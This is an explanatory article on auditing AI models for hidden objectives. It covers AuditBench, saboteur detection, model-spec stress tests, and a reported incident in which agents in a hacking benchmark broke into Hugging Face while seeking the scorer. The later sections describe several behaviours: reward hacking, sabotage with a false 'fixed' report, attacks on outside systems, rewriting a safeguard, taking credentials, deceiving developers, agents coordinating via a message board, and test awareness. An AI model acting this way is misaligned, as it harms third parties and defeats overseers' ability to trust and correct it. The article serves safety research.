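An audit that finds nothing may have missed something, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted an objective. Because they know the objective, they can count how often a method finds it and compare methods on the same model. If they include models with nothing planted, they can also count false alarms.

Success at finding planted objectives may not carry over to objectives that arise naturally. The AuditBench paper cites evidence that narrow additional training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, whereas a naturally acquired objective might be spread more widely. Nobody can write a list of correct answers for a natural objective, and auditors may not think of the right hypothesis. But a natural objective could be easier to find because nobody will have trained the model specifically to withstand interrogation.

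### Automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built agents that can start over each time. Its investigator agent solved the original game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had the system combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

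Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for worrying behaviour of any kind. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

AuditBench gave automated auditors a much larger set of targets. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary that, before this second step, models taught by example confessed on about 9% of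 prompts and those taught by documents on about 51%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and could always chat with the model too. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The table shows average success rates in per cent for some of the tools.

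| Additional tool | Uses model internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Completing plain text, many prompts | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | No | 53.2 |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, many prompts | No | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9 |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

"Many prompts" means another language model wrote a varied set of inputs for the technique. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than chatting, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

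The top score also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models taught by documents, but its overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models taught by example. On the hardest group, taught by example with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real models are more likely to resemble this group in one respect, since their training data is unlikely to describe their hidden behaviour.

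Access to the weights gave the agent limited help. Tools that use the model's internals raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught by documents and given the weaker concealment training. With the stronger training, the tools lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. But it found it in 15 runs with each of two techniques that don't use internals. The agent was a fairly weak investigator and could write only 25,000 tokens, so a better one might gain more from the same access.

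Some tools harmed the investigation by producing false leads. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these instead of looking elsewhere. The agent also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that became more enthusiastic over the conversation, but the agent mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

AuditBench doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent can make ten guesses. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know that rate. False alarms were a problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Prompting the models and reading transcripts failed to detect the planted ones, and probes of the models' internals correctly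 identified one but also gave false positives.

### Auditing a model before release

Anthropic audits its new models before releasing them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. When one of the saboteurs had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the checks for misbehaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed.

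An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two. Guessing would rarely get all five right, but two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The harmless models also gave him some cause for suspicion, since one had given a false report while acting as a monitor.

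The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found incriminating conversations with the other two and usually flagged them individually, but they didn't stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman identified the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This suggests that automated audits should show a person their worst examples and not rely on average scores.

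Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the experiment tests only the easier case. A model would be much harder to catch if it made its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Models' ability to recognise tests already affects what real audits can establish. OpenAI gave the outside evaluator Apollo Research three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

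### What the auditor compares the model with

In an auditing game, the organisers decide what counts as a hidden fault. In a real audit, the auditor can establish that a behaviour exists, but needs the developer's written specification to tell whether it was intended. One AuditBench model, for example, gives great weight to animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. One developer might consider this a serious fault, while another might have asked for it.

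Some developers have such documents. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and trains models on examples of how its principles apply. But a specification can't settle a dispute about a model's values if the principles in it conflict. For example, a user might ask for a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. A model that is supposed to follow instructions and be truthful can't fully do both in this case.

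In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) included this example among more than 300,000 scenarios that each set two legitimate values against each other. They collected answers from twelve models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. They used the standard deviation of these ratings to measure how much the models disagreed. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

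The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three language models. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, since at least one should satisfy a clear specification. When they read such cases, they also found direct contradictions between the Model Spec's principles.

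The argument is reasonable but doesn't apply to every case. The five models come from one company and may share a fault from training. The count also includes answers the judges called ambiguous, and the scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the 9.7% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests expose a conflict.

The disagreement between the judges is more worrying for auditors. Each pair agreed on only about 70% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

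κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given these figures, the judges would have agreed on about 48% of the answers by chance. Many of their disagreements came from reading the same wording differently. All five models failed in 9.7% of the high-disagreement scenarios when it took a majority of judges to fail an answer, and in 49.4% when it took only one. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if neither overlooked any evidence. Developers can reduce this risk by giving auditors worked examples of difficult cases and stating which principle takes priority.

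## Agents that departed from their operators' intent without an attacker: the Hugging Face incident

Auditors try to find a wrong objective before it does damage, but in July 2026 OpenAI learned how some of its agents would behave only after they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had told them to break in, and nobody had planted an objective in them. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises.

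Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records.

### What happened in July

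The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must break in through a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

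From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. On 8 July, some of them began leaving each other messages and gained access to the internet. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

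The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to the attack and informed Hugging Face, and it went public on 21 July.

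Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signs of trouble and failed to act on others. In May, agents in training left notes for each other and reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. OpenAI paused its tests, made repairs and restarted on 7 July. Monitoring had therefore detected something important before the attack, but the incident responders did not yet understand what it meant.

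### The task, the score and the limits

The agents' task was to break into one program through one named flaw. Their score depended only on whether they submitted the right flag. Their operators also expected them to leave other companies' computers alone, a kind of limit people often take for granted.

An agent that could do its task had little reason to go beyond these limits, but many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An agent with an impossible task could get the flag only by some other route, which the instructions ruled out.

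Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second model would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that model, and their search for information about it led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's understanding is that OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

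No outsider manipulated the agents, but they influenced each other. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. This resembles prompt injection, because text from a source with no authority changed what an agent did. However, the agents that found the message board had usually already been looking for a way to cheat.

### How training can reward the wrong result

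OpenAI classes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery charges, and its reward is the share of ten tests that the program passes. A genuine repair might work for 70% of customers' orders and pass seven tests, for a reward of 0.7. The agent could instead look up the ten expected answers and make the program return them for the ten test orders. It would then get a reward of 1.0 for a program that fails on nearly every real order.

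Reinforcement learning then makes the cheating more common. If three honest repairs each score 0.7 and one cheating attempt scores 1, the average reward is 0.775. The cheating attempt is 0.225 above the average and each honest one is 0.075 below it, so training shifts the model towards cheating. The effect is even stronger when the task is impossible, because every honest attempt scores zero and training can reward only cheating.

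OpenAI found cases in which the models behind the incident had been rewarded for cheating during training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the set-up that let it copy the original. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the page had no way of setting one. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time directly. When OpenAI reviewed earlier runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased during training. It says it tries to correct faulty tasks but can't catch them all at the scale of its training.

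### Which parts of the incident fit

The prominence of impossible tasks on the message board fits this explanation well. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, since an agent stops when it solves its task but keeps looking around when it can't. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

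The agents' written reasoning also supports this explanation. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. About 60% seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and about 30% in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both are ways of getting a score without doing the task, but keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that are looking for the scorer.

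Simple score-seeking is a poorer explanation of how the agents treated each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. One agent agreed to end its run early for this reason after others pressed it to, although it had a very large budget left. It had reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway, so this was not pure self-sacrifice. OpenAI thinks that training models to work in teams, using a tool provided for that purpose, may have taught them to cooperate when nobody had asked them to.

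Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the limits can't explain the attack. Some also questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

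These findings about motives are tentative. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but found that it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. Written reasoning can also leave out what drove a decision, as the hint experiments showed.

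Nobody outside OpenAI has tested what caused the behaviour. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so METR couldn't rerun it with tasks that could be completed, or without a message board, to see whether the agents would still have attacked. The agreed scope of METR's work also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

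### Would the usual safeguards have been enough?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident. In preliminary tests, the software and instructions in those products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. A second model that reviews risky commands would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried it on.

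This is good news for customers, but OpenAI had removed some of these safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running at once. A single agent that broke through could tell the others how, as happened in July.

### Testing whether an agent stays within its authority

Researchers test whether an agent respects the limits of its task by blocking or obstructing the permitted route, leaving a forbidden one open, and counting how often the agent takes the forbidden one. Taking the forbidden route must do no real harm, and it should require deliberate effort so that researchers don't mistake an accident for a violation.

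OpenAI built one such test after the incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a second flag as bait, or a honeypot, in a service that was not part of the target. An agent that stays within its authority will leave the honeypot alone, however often it fails at its real task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent failed this test and others in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

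| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | A substantial attack on the planted service | 55.4 | 0 |
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting around a command that a reviewing model had refused | 5 | 0 |
| Message board | Following improper instructions found there | 52 | 0 |
| Office work | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8 | 3.4 |
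| Office work, with rules on when to ask | The same | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Astra did much better than Sol in every row. It left the bait alone in the honeypot tasks even though it solved only 1.3% of them legitimately. The office results suggest that clear rules cannot replace training. Telling the models when to ask for approval more than halved Sol's failures but hardly changed Astra's, and Astra still made unauthorised payments in 4.3% of the relevant runs.

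On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One reason is that if the true failure rate were 0.6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent runs. At that rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 120 failures. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for situations like the one tested. The honeypot test used two planted services in one kind of hacking exercise, so it provides much weaker evidence about an agent with access to a company's accounts.

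Astra overstepped in OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' coding tasks. In one case, a user asked for an emergency change to be released directly from an unreviewed version of the software. A safeguard allowed releases only from a reviewed version, so Astra rewrote the safeguard. In another case, without clear permission, Astra took a password-like token from a running service to read messages. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

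### The AI Security Institute's simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a situation closer to the July incident. The agent faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated the responses to the agent's actions, so it could not reach any real system. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use.

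OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. Instructions that ruled out internet use more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The drop is a strong argument for writing down even the limits that seem obvious, but the two remaining runs show that some agents will ignore a written limit.

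Astra had clean results in several of OpenAI's own tests, but not in this one. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

Like the agents in July, Astra often reasoned about the limits of its task before going beyond them. The institute found that Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its reasoning identified them as automated.

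### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes good results less convincing, because the model might behave differently when it thinks the consequences are real. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but oversteps 5% of the time otherwise. Testers would see a failure rate of

(1 − 0.9) × 5% = 0.5%

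which is a tenth of the rate to expect in real use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the institute's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked because it saw that nobody could get hurt. That would still be a dangerous habit, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described part of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their task.

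In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. To allow for this, OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Astra's advantage therefore isn't explained by awareness that the models wrote down, though it might still be explained by awareness they didn't, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

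The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and rejects any general claim about a model's alignment based on failure rates in everyday tasks. Rejecting such claims seems right when they are as broad as OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". But the tests support narrower claims. Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs and Astra in none, and a developer choosing between the two for similar work should take that into account.

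### Tests that can block a model

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has run alignment tests on Astra-based models before making them widely available to its own staff as coding agents. Models that fail are not made widely available, and all models must first go through an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused any work with these models that did not meet its new safeguards until the work complied.

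A developer can hold a model back without knowing its exact failure rate or whether it recognised the test, because an agent that oversteps when it may be under observation is already a poor candidate for release. Developers also have to repeat these tests for each version, because further training can change how a model behaves.

### Safety cases before training continues

Holding back a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the research model was never meant for release. OpenAI has proposed that developers also make a safety case before a frontier model's training continues. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a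 system is acceptably safe to deploy, so applying them to training would move the check earlier in development.

For the July tests, a safety case might have claimed that the agents could not reach outside systems, that staff would stop them if they did, and that the agents would not attack anyone either way. Each claim would have needed evidence, but the first two were already in doubt because agents had reached the internet in May and staff had let a run continue after the alert in June. Someone would have had to explain in writing why the tests could go ahead despite these events, though a written case would not have made the events easier to detect.

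A safety case can also make weak protection look strong. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if one weakness defeats all three. OpenAI now says that controls must be independent, but this is hard to demonstrate when agents share discoveries and look for weaknesses in every control. The third claim, about how the agents would behave, would rest largely on scope tests that a model may recognise as tests. A reviewer with the power to reject the case would therefore need to see the failed runs and training records as well as the developer's summary.
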